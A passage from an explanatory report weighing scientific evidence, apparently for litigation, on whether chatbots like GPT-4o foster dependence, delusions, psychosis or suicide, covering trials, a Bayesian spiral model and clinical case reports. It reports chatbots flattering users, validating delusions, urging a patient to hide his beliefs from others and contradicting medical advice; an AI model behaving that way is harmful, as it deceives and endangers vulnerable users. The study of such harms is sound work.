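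The differences between the randomized groups were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, voice users scored 0.03 or 0.04 lower than text users, and people with assigned personal topics scored 0.03 higher than people who chose their own. Random assignment doesn't fully protect these figures from bias, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for minutes of use, and the voices led people to talk longer (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, against 4.4 by text). If long conversations do harm, the adjustment hides some of the harm the voices did. Loneliness also fell slightly over the trial, but no group went without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain the drop, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

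A larger trial found that a chatbot's warmth made no difference to mental health (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Researchers at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had 2,028 British adults talk every weekday for four weeks to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, to create five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship.

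Warm versions of the chatbot lifted people's mood during a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold versions did, but the advantage shrank over the month. By the end, the two groups' emotional health was the same, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which makes a large average effect of warmth unlikely, at least over four weeks. People assigned to discuss emotional matters finished 0.06 standard deviations worse off than people assigned to discuss politics. The authors think the emotional group probably missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed, because people in a separate study who talked to the chatbot only once ended the month in about the same state as that group. But they didn't randomize people between the two studies.

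Chatbots can also help users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did. In another trial, daily texting with a randomly chosen person worked better than texting a chatbot. Defendants will cite the benefits, and they are probably right about the average user, but a particular plaintiff may not have benefited.

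### Dependence

The evidence for dependence is stronger. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used warm versions of the model reported 6 points more sadness (on a 100-point scale) when conversations ended than people who used cold ones. They were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The effect peaked at moderate warmth and weakened when the model was effusive. The researchers also measured the warmth of models released in 2025, and the typical one was already a little over halfway from the unmodified Llama to that peak.

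Self-reports of sadness are easy to doubt, so the researchers added a behavioral test. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. But warm versions as a group didn't get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones.

As the weeks passed, about 23 percent of participants liked the chatbot less but found parting from it sadder, a pattern the authors regard as a signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern, which works out to a relative risk of about 1.2. For people who had both a warm version and emotional topics, it was one more for every 11, or a relative risk of about 1.5 and an attributable fraction of a third. Even at face value, this falls short of the doubling of risk that some courts look for, and the pattern isn't a diagnosis.

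### Flattery, certainty and apology

Several experiments have varied sycophancy itself, the defect emphasized in most of the GPT-4o complaints. The best known is by a Stanford-led team, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each spent eight turns discussing a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

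On seven-point scales, people who used the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were about 13 percent more inclined to return to it. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of the others. In another of the experiments, people who believed a reply came from an AI system trusted it less than people who believed a human had written it, but the reply swayed both groups equally. This weakens the argument that users discount a chatbot's praise because they know it comes from a chatbot.

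The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The one-point difference is therefore between approving and disapproving chatbots, and criticism may have changed people's minds more than flattery did. In a design-defect case, the jury has to compare the product with a safer alternative, and a company can argue that nobody would buy a chatbot that takes the other side in every quarrel.

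In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot, for three weeks. Participants given a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it twelve times. All three chatbots used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. A second pass removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

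People who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also less strongly preferred friends and family over the chatbot for advice. Both differences were about 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. The preference for advice was the only one of their four main outcomes that changed. Sycophancy had no significant effect on the other three, which were intellectual humility, how well people felt other humans understood them, and whether they rated themselves above average.

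People with the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. This fits the suspicion that criticism produced part of the effect in the Stanford-led experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues also found no sign that people with weaker social ties were affected more. This counts somewhat against the theory that isolation makes users vulnerable, though a general sample contains few severely isolated people.

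Chatbots instructed to persuade can also change people's beliefs about conspiracy theories and politics. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 percent, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments testing 19 models on 707 political issues with about 77,000 British participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and giving it instructions on rhetoric made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Akbulut and colleagues note that tailoring the argument to the individual had only a small effect by comparison.

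In these persuasion experiments, the model had a position to argue for, whereas a sycophantic chatbot adopts the user's position. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that conversation with a machine can change entrenched beliefs than that flattery from one can.

### Acting on a chatbot's advice

An injury usually requires someone to act, but few trials have followed people after the conversation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, is an exception. In it, 2,302 British adults talked for 20 minutes with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o about a problem with their health, work or relationships, or about hobbies if they were in the control group. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent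 of the control group. Even among people who had rated their problem as very severe, 62 percent said they had followed it. The advice didn't noticeably help. Conversations about problems briefly lowered well-being, and by the follow-up the two groups' well-being did not differ.

These figures help a plaintiff rebut the claim that nobody acts on a chatbot's advice. They are weaker evidence of but-for causation, because nobody checked what the participants actually did, and a person who goes for a walk after a chatbot recommends one might have gone anyway. The trial also can't show how people respond to dangerous advice, because a filter caught replies that looked harmful and had the model replace them. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one such harmful-looking reply.

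The California petition blames users' attachment to GPT-4o partly on its memory, but there is little experimental evidence for this. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a chatbot that could draw on earlier conversations and found mostly no effect, although those participants saw it as slightly more of a friend. Akbulut and colleagues assigned 992 people to discuss relationships in five daily conversations with a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a profile of the user, or one with neither. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalization. In the UK trial of advice, giving GPT-4o personal details raised the share who reported following its suggestions from 73.6 to 77.7 percent, and those people also reported higher well-being.

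### The feedback loop

Small effects over a few weeks don't look much like the cases in the lawsuits, in which a user's beliefs grew steadily more extreme over months. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose a mechanism that could connect them. When a user mentions a suspicion, the model tends to validate it because its training rewarded replies that people liked. The user takes the agreement as independent confirmation and states the suspicion more firmly. The firmer statement becomes part of the text the model works from, which makes its next reply more likely to agree. A user who has withdrawn from other people has nobody to interrupt this process.

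One study simulated 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a worker with some degree of paranoia and the other a chatbot with one of six personalities. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. Because software played the human, the result is evidence about how the model reacts to paranoid messages, with limited relevance to people.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models the idea mathematically to test whether a perfectly rational user could be caught in the loop. In the model, vaccines are safe, but the user starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that they are dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps.

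1. The user voices one of the two opinions, choosing "dangerous" with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing toward the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and asserts whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, true or not. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
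4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot chose its fact impartially.

A fact that suggests vaccines are dangerous is 1.5 times as likely (3/5 divided by 2/5) if they are dangerous as if they are safe, so hearing one multiplies the user's odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. One such reply raises her belief from 50 percent to 60, a second to 69 and a third to 77. To become 99 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, which the authors call a catastrophic spiral, she needs twelve more replies suggesting danger than suggesting safety. The process becomes a loop because at 60 percent she voices the false belief more often than the true one, so a sycophantic chatbot confirms it more often.

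Researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π, the probability that a reply is sycophantic. Almost no simulated users spiraled with an impartial chatbot, while half did with a completely sycophantic one. The rate was above the impartial baseline even when one reply in ten was sycophantic. A chatbot that made random false claims also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every value of π. This comparison separates the effect of agreement from the effect of error.

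They then tried two remedies, separately and together.

| | User who trusts the chatbot | User who knows it may be sycophantic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot that may invent facts | Spirals rise with π, up to half of all users | Far fewer spirals, but above the baseline when π is between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Chatbot that may only select true facts | Fewer spirals, but above the baseline from π = 0.1 | Fewer still than for a trusting user, but above the baseline from π = 0.2 |

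Selected truths can reinforce a false belief because the chatbot chooses which of two facts to present. Only 40 percent of all facts support the false belief, but when the user voices it, at least one of the two facts will support it 64 percent of the time (1 − (3/5)²). A wary user can learn to discount a chatbot that agrees with everything, but partial sycophancy is harder to detect, especially when every statement is true.

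The model leaves out most of what protects people, since its user hears only from the chatbot and begins undecided. If she started out 95 percent sure that vaccines are safe, she would need 19 more replies on the wrong side instead of 12, and she would rarely voice the false belief at all. Chandra and colleagues call their ideal reasoners an upper bound on how well humans could resist, but a stubborn person who ignores the chatbot would do better than the trusting user in the model. Being 99 percent sure of something false also isn't a delusion in the psychiatric sense, because psychiatrists look for a belief that survives contrary evidence, and this user would abandon hers if the evidence changed.

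In court, the model would serve as evidence of plausibility, one of the Bradford Hill considerations. It could help rebut a company's claim that the user's irrationality was to blame, or that a warning about sycophancy would have been enough. It can't establish how often spirals happen to real people, and the authors chose its numerical settings somewhat arbitrarily.

### Tests with simulated users

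Ethics boards would not let researchers expose suicidal volunteers to a chatbot that might encourage suicide. Simulated-user tests avoid this problem by replacing the volunteer with scripted messages. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations in which a simulated user was developing delusions. The models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one.

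In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) took 18 reported cases of suicide, psychosis, homicide and other harm, and used GPT-5 to generate 2,160 variations with users of different ages, sexes and incomes. They ran each variation on GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Sao10K Euryale, then used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to rate the replies. It rated 37 percent as making harm more likely and 53 percent as making it less likely.

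The researchers built every scenario from a case that had ended badly, so the 37 percent isn't an estimate of how often chatbots harm people. GPT-5-mini judged each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, and no human clinicians answered the same messages for comparison. In the UK trial of ordinary advice, reviewers found that only 0.09 percent of GPT-4o's replies were potentially harmful. The models and graders differed, but the choice of conversations probably explains much of the gap.

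In these scenarios, the user's messages moved from early symptoms to crisis because the researchers had written them to follow clinical models of how each illness develops. A simulated user can't be injured, and the scripted deterioration can't be evidence of the chatbot's effect. Such tests can reveal a hazard, meaning that the system will produce dangerous replies under certain conditions. If the scripts resemble what real users write, this can help prove that a product was defective or that its maker should have foreseen trouble.

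### From a shift in attitude to an injury

Based on this evidence, an expert could testify with some confidence that a chatbot's manner affects how attached people become to it and how they judge their own conflicts. Using the same evidence to argue that a chatbot caused psychosis or suicide would invite the objection that defeated the baby-food experts, because feeling more in the right about a quarrel is very different from having a delusion.

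The trials also used older versions of GPT-4o. The California petition blames the model as it was in and after April 2025, whereas the UK advice trial used the May 2024 version, the three-week sycophancy trial used the November 2024 version, and Fang and colleagues published their results in March 2025. Experts would have to show that the sycophancy in the trials resembled what the plaintiffs encountered.

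A small average shift can matter at the extremes, though defendants will stress how small the effects were. Suppose that suspicion of other people follows a bell curve, and that anyone more than three standard deviations above the average is ill. If a chatbot raised everyone's suspicion by 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found, the share of people past that threshold would nearly double, from 0.13 to 0.26 percent. This calculation assumes that people near the threshold shift as much as everyone else, but they might shift much more or not at all. None of these trials measured suspicion or recruited enough people near the threshold to test that assumption.

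## Is there evidence that chatbots raise the risk of psychosis, suicide or other serious harm?

Trials with a few thousand volunteers are too small to detect effects on rare outcomes such as psychosis and suicide, so the evidence has to come from patients, health records, surveys and the companies' own data. Psychiatrists have described people whose delusions grew during long conversations with a chatbot, and in some of these cases the logs contain messages from the chatbot encouraging the delusions. Chatbots have therefore probably made some people's illnesses worse. The evidence is much weaker on whether people who use chatbots become psychotic or die by suicide more often than similar people who don't.

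### Case reports

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes "Ms. A," a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic. After a 36-hour "sleep deficit" on call, she asked GPT-4o to help her find an AI version of her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him. During another sleepless night she pressed it with more details about him, and it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with him. Her delusions cleared with medication, and she went home after seven days.

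Ms. A also had depression and anxiety, took a stimulant for ADHD, had hardly slept, and described a long-standing tendency toward magical thinking. Her delusions returned three months later, after she had gone back to using ChatGPT. That sequence resembles the stop-and-restart evidence in *Neurontin*, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and slept badly while traveling. ChatGPT was by then running GPT-5, which she found harder to manipulate, and the new delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

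Pierre and colleagues think the second episode supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. They also conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped form her first delusions. Both could be true, because a chatbot can shape what a psychotic person believes without having caused the psychosis.

A Danish case has fewer rival explanations. A student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, gave ChatGPT about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs. In the log, ChatGPT endorses these ideas and urges him to keep them from people who didn't understand him. His psychiatrists agreed with him that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT. But a first manic episode often comes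 in early adulthood, and he was under strain, with serious illness in his family and a thesis to finish. He went public about six months after leaving the hospital, when he read a newspaper article about similar cases. His view of what caused the illness might have changed by then, though the log still preserves what ChatGPT told him at the time.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) treats the chatbot as a contributor to the psychosis rather than its main cause. The patient, a man in his thirties, had taken several drugs before he became manic. The chatbot then supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

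Case reports can establish the order of events, especially when doctors have the chat logs, but not how often such events occur, because doctors publish unusual cases. Few doctors would write up a patient who told a chatbot about a strange belief and took its advice to see a doctor.

### Reports to a support group

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports that people sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Clinicians who read the reports found delusions in 102, and in 50 of those they judged that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Grandiose delusions were 1.7 times as common as persecutory ones. Four reports described a death by suicide.

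The study has no comparison group, since everyone who filled in the form wanted to report harm, and the researchers couldn't verify any diagnosis. A previous psychiatric diagnosis appears in 55 percent of users' own reports but only 9 percent of those from relatives and friends, whose form didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. The lower figure therefore isn't evidence that those users had been well. The clinicians suspected a new mental illness in 45 percent of all reports, but before they settled their disagreements, their ratings on this point had a kappa of only 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so the 45 percent figure is a poor basis for claiming that chatbots make healthy people psychotic.

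In the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that in April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and that ChatGPT gained a memory of past conversations the same month. The timing fits the plaintiffs' theory, but it could also be explained by when the survey was done. It opened in August 2025, after months of newspaper stories about chatbot delusions, and people tend to report recent events.

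How researchers collect cases also affects which harm looks most common. Delusions were the most common harm in the support group's reports, but suicidal thoughts and behavior were the most common in news stories, according to *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*.

### Searches of health records

A group led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University who warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients across the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric service, so the study did not rely on volunteers. The group looked for "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings in notes from September 2022 to June 2025 and found a match for 126 patients. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. The most common possible harms involved delusions (11 patients), suicidality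 or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

Dividing 38 by 54,000 doesn't give the risk of harm, because doctors weren't routinely asking about chatbots and nobody knows how many of the patients used one. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg." He may be right that more cases went unrecorded, but constructive uses probably did too. He accepts that a causal link is difficult to prove, but argues that doctors know enough to urge caution in people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That advice is reasonable, and giving it requires less evidence than awarding damages.

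Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, added comparison groups. They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and divided them into three groups. Chatbot use had apparently made the psychosis worse in 28 patients. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

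Of the 28 patients whom a chatbot had apparently made worse, 17 (61 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 8 of the 28 who had delusions about AI and 3 of the 17 neutral users. The researchers suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. The difference may also arise because doctors take a fuller history from someone who has never been psychotic before, and so record more about chatbots. Few of the patients who apparently got worse had been entirely well beforehand, since 24 of the 28 had received outpatient treatment and 16 had spent time in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers thought that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only 3. If that pattern is typical, more plaintiffs will have a good claim for a worsened illness than for a new one.

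The comparison can't show that chatbots cause psychosis, because the patients in all three groups were psychotic. It is also partly circular, because the researchers sorted patients by whether chatbot use had made them worse, which a causal study would have to determine. They note that 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But the 23 months after the release make up 57 percent of the study period, and chatbot use was growing throughout, so most cases would probably have come then whichever model people were using.

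### Surveys and follow-up studies

Surveys can include healthy people. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 and analyzed 952 responses. The questionnaire screens for early symptoms of psychosis and the distress they cause. A high score means elevated risk but isn't a diagnosis. People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot, but among people who had tried one, those at elevated risk used chatbots more often.

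| | Use several times a day | Use less often | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elevated risk of psychosis | 53 | 188 | 241 |
| Low risk | 60 | 544 | 604 |
| Total | 113 | 732 | 845 |

Of people at elevated risk, 22 percent used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10 percent of people at low risk, a ratio of 2.2. Of people who used chatbots that often, 47 percent were at elevated risk, compared with 26 percent of other users, a ratio of 1.8. A defense expert would quote the first ratio as evidence that vulnerable people seek out chatbots, and a plaintiff's expert would quote the second. Both ratios describe the same 845 people, and since the researchers questioned each person only once, the survey can't show whether heavy use or elevated risk came first.

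For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 adults in April and May 2025. After adjustment for age, income and other social characteristics, people who used AI at least daily had 29 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression than people who didn't use it. Perlis and colleagues wrote that their results were equally consistent with depression leading people to use AI more.

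In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) then looked at people who had answered more than one survey. They used target trial emulation, in which researchers plan the randomized trial they would like to run, then follow that plan as closely as they can with existing data. The team compared people who used AI at least several times a week with people who used it less. At follow-up, the frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on a 27-point depression scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, the researchers concluded that the earlier association may have come from confounding and that any effect across the population is likely to be modest.

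OpenAI's lawyers will probably cite this study, and it is fairly good evidence that AI use doesn't make most adults depressed. It is much weaker evidence about people who are badly hurt. If frequent AI use made 5 percent of people worse by 5 points and left everyone else unchanged, the average would rise by 0.25 points, which is well inside the confidence interval. Only 16 percent of the original 19,099 participants returned for the follow-up, and people who had become seriously ill may have been less likely to return. In addition, the last survey ended in January 2025, three months before the GPT-4o update.

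The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7 percent said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Without the transcripts, nobody can tell whether the chatbot did so or handled the subject clumsily. The review also cites a longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, which supports the view that causation runs at least partly from poor mental health to AI use.

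### Evidence of benefit

Some AI products seem to help people a little. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial at several universities in which students who used an AI well-being app became slightly less lonely and felt slightly more that they belonged (standardized effects of 0.03 and 0.04). The app was designed to support well-being, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT or Character.AI.

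Giving up AI can also help. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Stanford researchers randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and checked their lists of recent conversations for cheating. The longer break reduced loneliness. The two results don't conflict, because one trial gave students a specialized app and the other took general-purpose assistants away from people who already used them.

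Neither trial could measure an effect on suicide. Some people may be alive because a chatbot persuaded them to call a crisis line, but they would be even harder to count than the people chatbots harmed, because prevented deaths aren't recorded.

### What company figures can show

The most widely quoted numbers come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) calculate that, with 800 million weekly users, these percentages represent roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively.

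The estimates depend on automated detection, and even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes when what it detects is rare. Suppose 500 in every million users show signs of psychosis, and the detector flags 400 of them but also wrongly flags 300 of the other 999,500. It would miss 100 people and flag 700, or 0.07 percent of users, and more than 40 percent of those flags would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods change.

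Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT caused the harm. At a suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, about the American rate, 112,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or more than 2,000 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have written to the chatbot shortly before they died, just as many would have used a search engine. To learn whether ChatGPT raised or lowered the number of deaths, researchers would need the suicide rate among comparable people who didn't use it or who used a different version.

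Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013 percent can't be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's figures, although they write that the two converge. Theirs is the share of mental health patients at one hospital system in whom doctors recorded a harmful interaction over more than three years. OpenAI's 0.07 percent is the share of all users whose messages looked worrying in a single week, and its 0.01 percent is the share of messages that did. The Danish study's 38 patients are also 0.07 percent of its total, but that is a coincidence.

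In a comparison by OpenAI, clinicians judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations, and 52 percent fewer in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. This helps plaintiffs who argue that a safer design was possible. But OpenAI compared only the replies, not what happened to users, so the results don't show how many people would have stayed well with that design.

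### Is "AI psychosis" a separate condition?

Psychiatrists disagree about whether "AI psychosis" deserves a diagnosis of its own, and Au Yeung and colleagues set out both sides. One argument for a separate diagnosis is that most reported cases involve delusions, with few of the hallucinations or disordered thoughts common in schizophrenia. Another is that a chatbot, unlike a television that features in a delusion, can reply and help the person build it. A recognized name could also prompt doctors to ask about chatbots and give researchers a standard definition.

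However, a chatbot may be only a new source of stress or a new subject for delusions. The International Classification of Diseases already includes acute and transient psychotic disorder, which would cover some of these episodes. The popular label "AI psychosis" also implies that AI is the cause, which nobody has established. People who have read about AI psychosis may begin to explain their own experiences that way, which can change what the label describes.

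A diagnosis that required chatbot use would also cause a problem for research, because every patient who had it would have used a chatbot by definition. A study would find a perfect association even if chatbots had no effect on the risk of psychosis. Researchers would do better to count all new cases of psychosis, whether or not the patients had used chatbots, and then compare how much people with and without psychosis had used them.

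Plaintiffs probably don't need the new diagnosis. A patient whose liver fails because of a drug can sue over the liver failure without a separate diagnosis for cases caused by that drug. The patients in the Vanderbilt study whom chatbots had apparently made worse mostly had familiar diagnoses, including bipolar disorder (7), schizophrenia (7) and unspecified psychosis (8). In court, they would lack a signature disease, meaning one whose diagnosis is itself strong evidence of its cause. Even if co-written delusions occurred only in chatbot users, they might show only where a delusion's content came from, not why the person became ill.

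### How many people a study would need

Suicide is common enough to be a major cause of death and rare enough to defeat most studies. To estimate how many people a study needs in each group, researchers use a standard approximation:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the risk in the unexposed group and p₂ is the risk in the exposed group. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

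About 14 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If chatbot use doubled that risk, a study would need to follow about 168,000 users and 168,000 non-users for a year to detect the difference, and it would expect about 47 deaths among the users and 24 among the non-users. Detecting a 20 percent increase would take about 3.1 million people in each group. First psychotic episodes are slightly more common, at 2 per 10,000 people a year, so detecting a doubling would take about 118,000 people per group.

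A study needs far more people if the danger affects only a few users. Suppose that 1 percent of users receive replies that multiply their risk of suicide by five, and the other 99 percent are unaffected. If both sets of users start with the same risk, the overall relative risk is 1.04, and a study comparing users with non-users would need about 71 million people in each group. If researchers could use chat logs to identify the people who received the dangerous replies, roughly 21,000 per group would be enough.

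### Designs for rare harms

A case-control study needs far fewer people because it starts with people who have died by suicide. Researchers would match them with living people of the same age, sex and psychiatric history, and compare the chatbot replies each group had received. If 10 percent of the comparison group had received the suspect replies, and such replies doubled the odds of suicide, about 280 people in each group would give the same 80 percent power. But the researchers would need logs for both groups, and two people with the same diagnosis may not have been equally ill at the time.

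A case-crossover study compares what each person was exposed to just before an event with what the same person was exposed to at an earlier, ordinary time. Suppose a study includes 200 people admitted to hospital with psychosis. In 60 cases, a chatbot endorsed a delusion during the week before admission but not during a week three months earlier, and in 20 cases the reverse was true. The estimated relative risk is 60/20, or 3. The other 120 people had the same exposure in both weeks, so they don't affect the estimate.

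A case-crossover study compares each person with themselves at another time, which removes confounding by anything that stays the same, such as genes or a difficult childhood. In 1997 Donald Redelmeier and Robert Tibshirani used the design to study 699 drivers who had mobile phones and had been in collisions, and found that the risk of a collision was about four times as high while a driver was on the phone. The design is harder to apply to chatbots because people may well write to one because they are becoming psychotic, whereas drivers don't make phone calls because they are about to crash. Also, a chatbot couldn't have endorsed a person's delusion three months ago if the person had no delusion then. A case-crossover study of chatbots would therefore need an exposure that the user didn't bring about.

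The self-controlled case series, a related design developed to study vaccines, follows each affected person over a longer period and compares the rate of events in exposed and unexposed time. Suppose that 300 people each had one psychiatric admission in two years, and that each spent a tenth of that time on a particular model version. If the version made no difference, about 30 admissions would fall in that tenth. If 54 did, the relative rate would be (54/0.1) / (246/0.9), or about 2. The company chooses when a new version arrives, which reduces the risk of reverse causation. The design works better for hospital admissions than for suicide, because a death ends the person's record and the standard method assumes that the event doesn't affect later exposure.

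An A/B test, in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a product, is better still. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a test that gave about 6,700 users a retrained chatbot for three weeks while a similar number kept the existing version. More users kept coming back to the new version, and the score for general distress in users' messages was almost the same for both (15.47 for the new version and 15.55 for the old). So companies can measure distress in a routine product test. But at the American suicide rate, researchers would expect about 0.05 suicides in each group in three weeks, and the logs don't show whether a user stopped writing because they were in the hospital or because they got bored.

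Companies might avoid the ethical problem of assigning people to a risky version by using data from tests they have already run. OpenAI gave its April 2025 update to a small share of users before releasing it to everyone. If researchers could link those users, and the users who kept the old version, to hospital and death records, they would have a randomized comparison like the one the plaintiffs in *Dolin* relied on. It might still include too few users to detect an effect on suicide.

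### What happened when GPT-4o changed

OpenAI released the sycophantic update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. Even so short a period might be enough to reveal an effect on suicides. If 500 million people had used the update for four days, about 770 of them would have died by suicide in that time anyway, at the American rate. A 20 percent increase would have added about 150 deaths, well beyond the normal variation of about 55 in either direction. The obstacle is that nobody outside the company knows which users had the update, and the company doesn't know which of them died.

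A four-day study would also miss any harm that takes weeks to develop, and withdrawing the update didn't remove all of GPT-4o's sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory feature arrived in the same month, so its effects could be confused with the update's. Since OpenAI didn't give the feature to every user at once, researchers could compare users who had both with users who had only the update.

Later changes lasted longer. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, restored GPT-4o for paying users after many complained, and announced its retirement in early 2026. For several months, paying users could go back to GPT-4o while others could not. The two groups differ in many ways, but researchers could compare how each group's rate of crisis messages or hospital admissions changed after August. If GPT-4o was harmful, the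 rate should have fallen more among non-paying users, who never regained access.

The final retirement is harder to interpret. Some users had described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and they seem to have felt something like grief when they lost it. A rise in distress after February 2026 could mean that GPT-4o had been helping people, or that it had made them dependent. Researchers would need to follow users long enough to see whether the distress passed.

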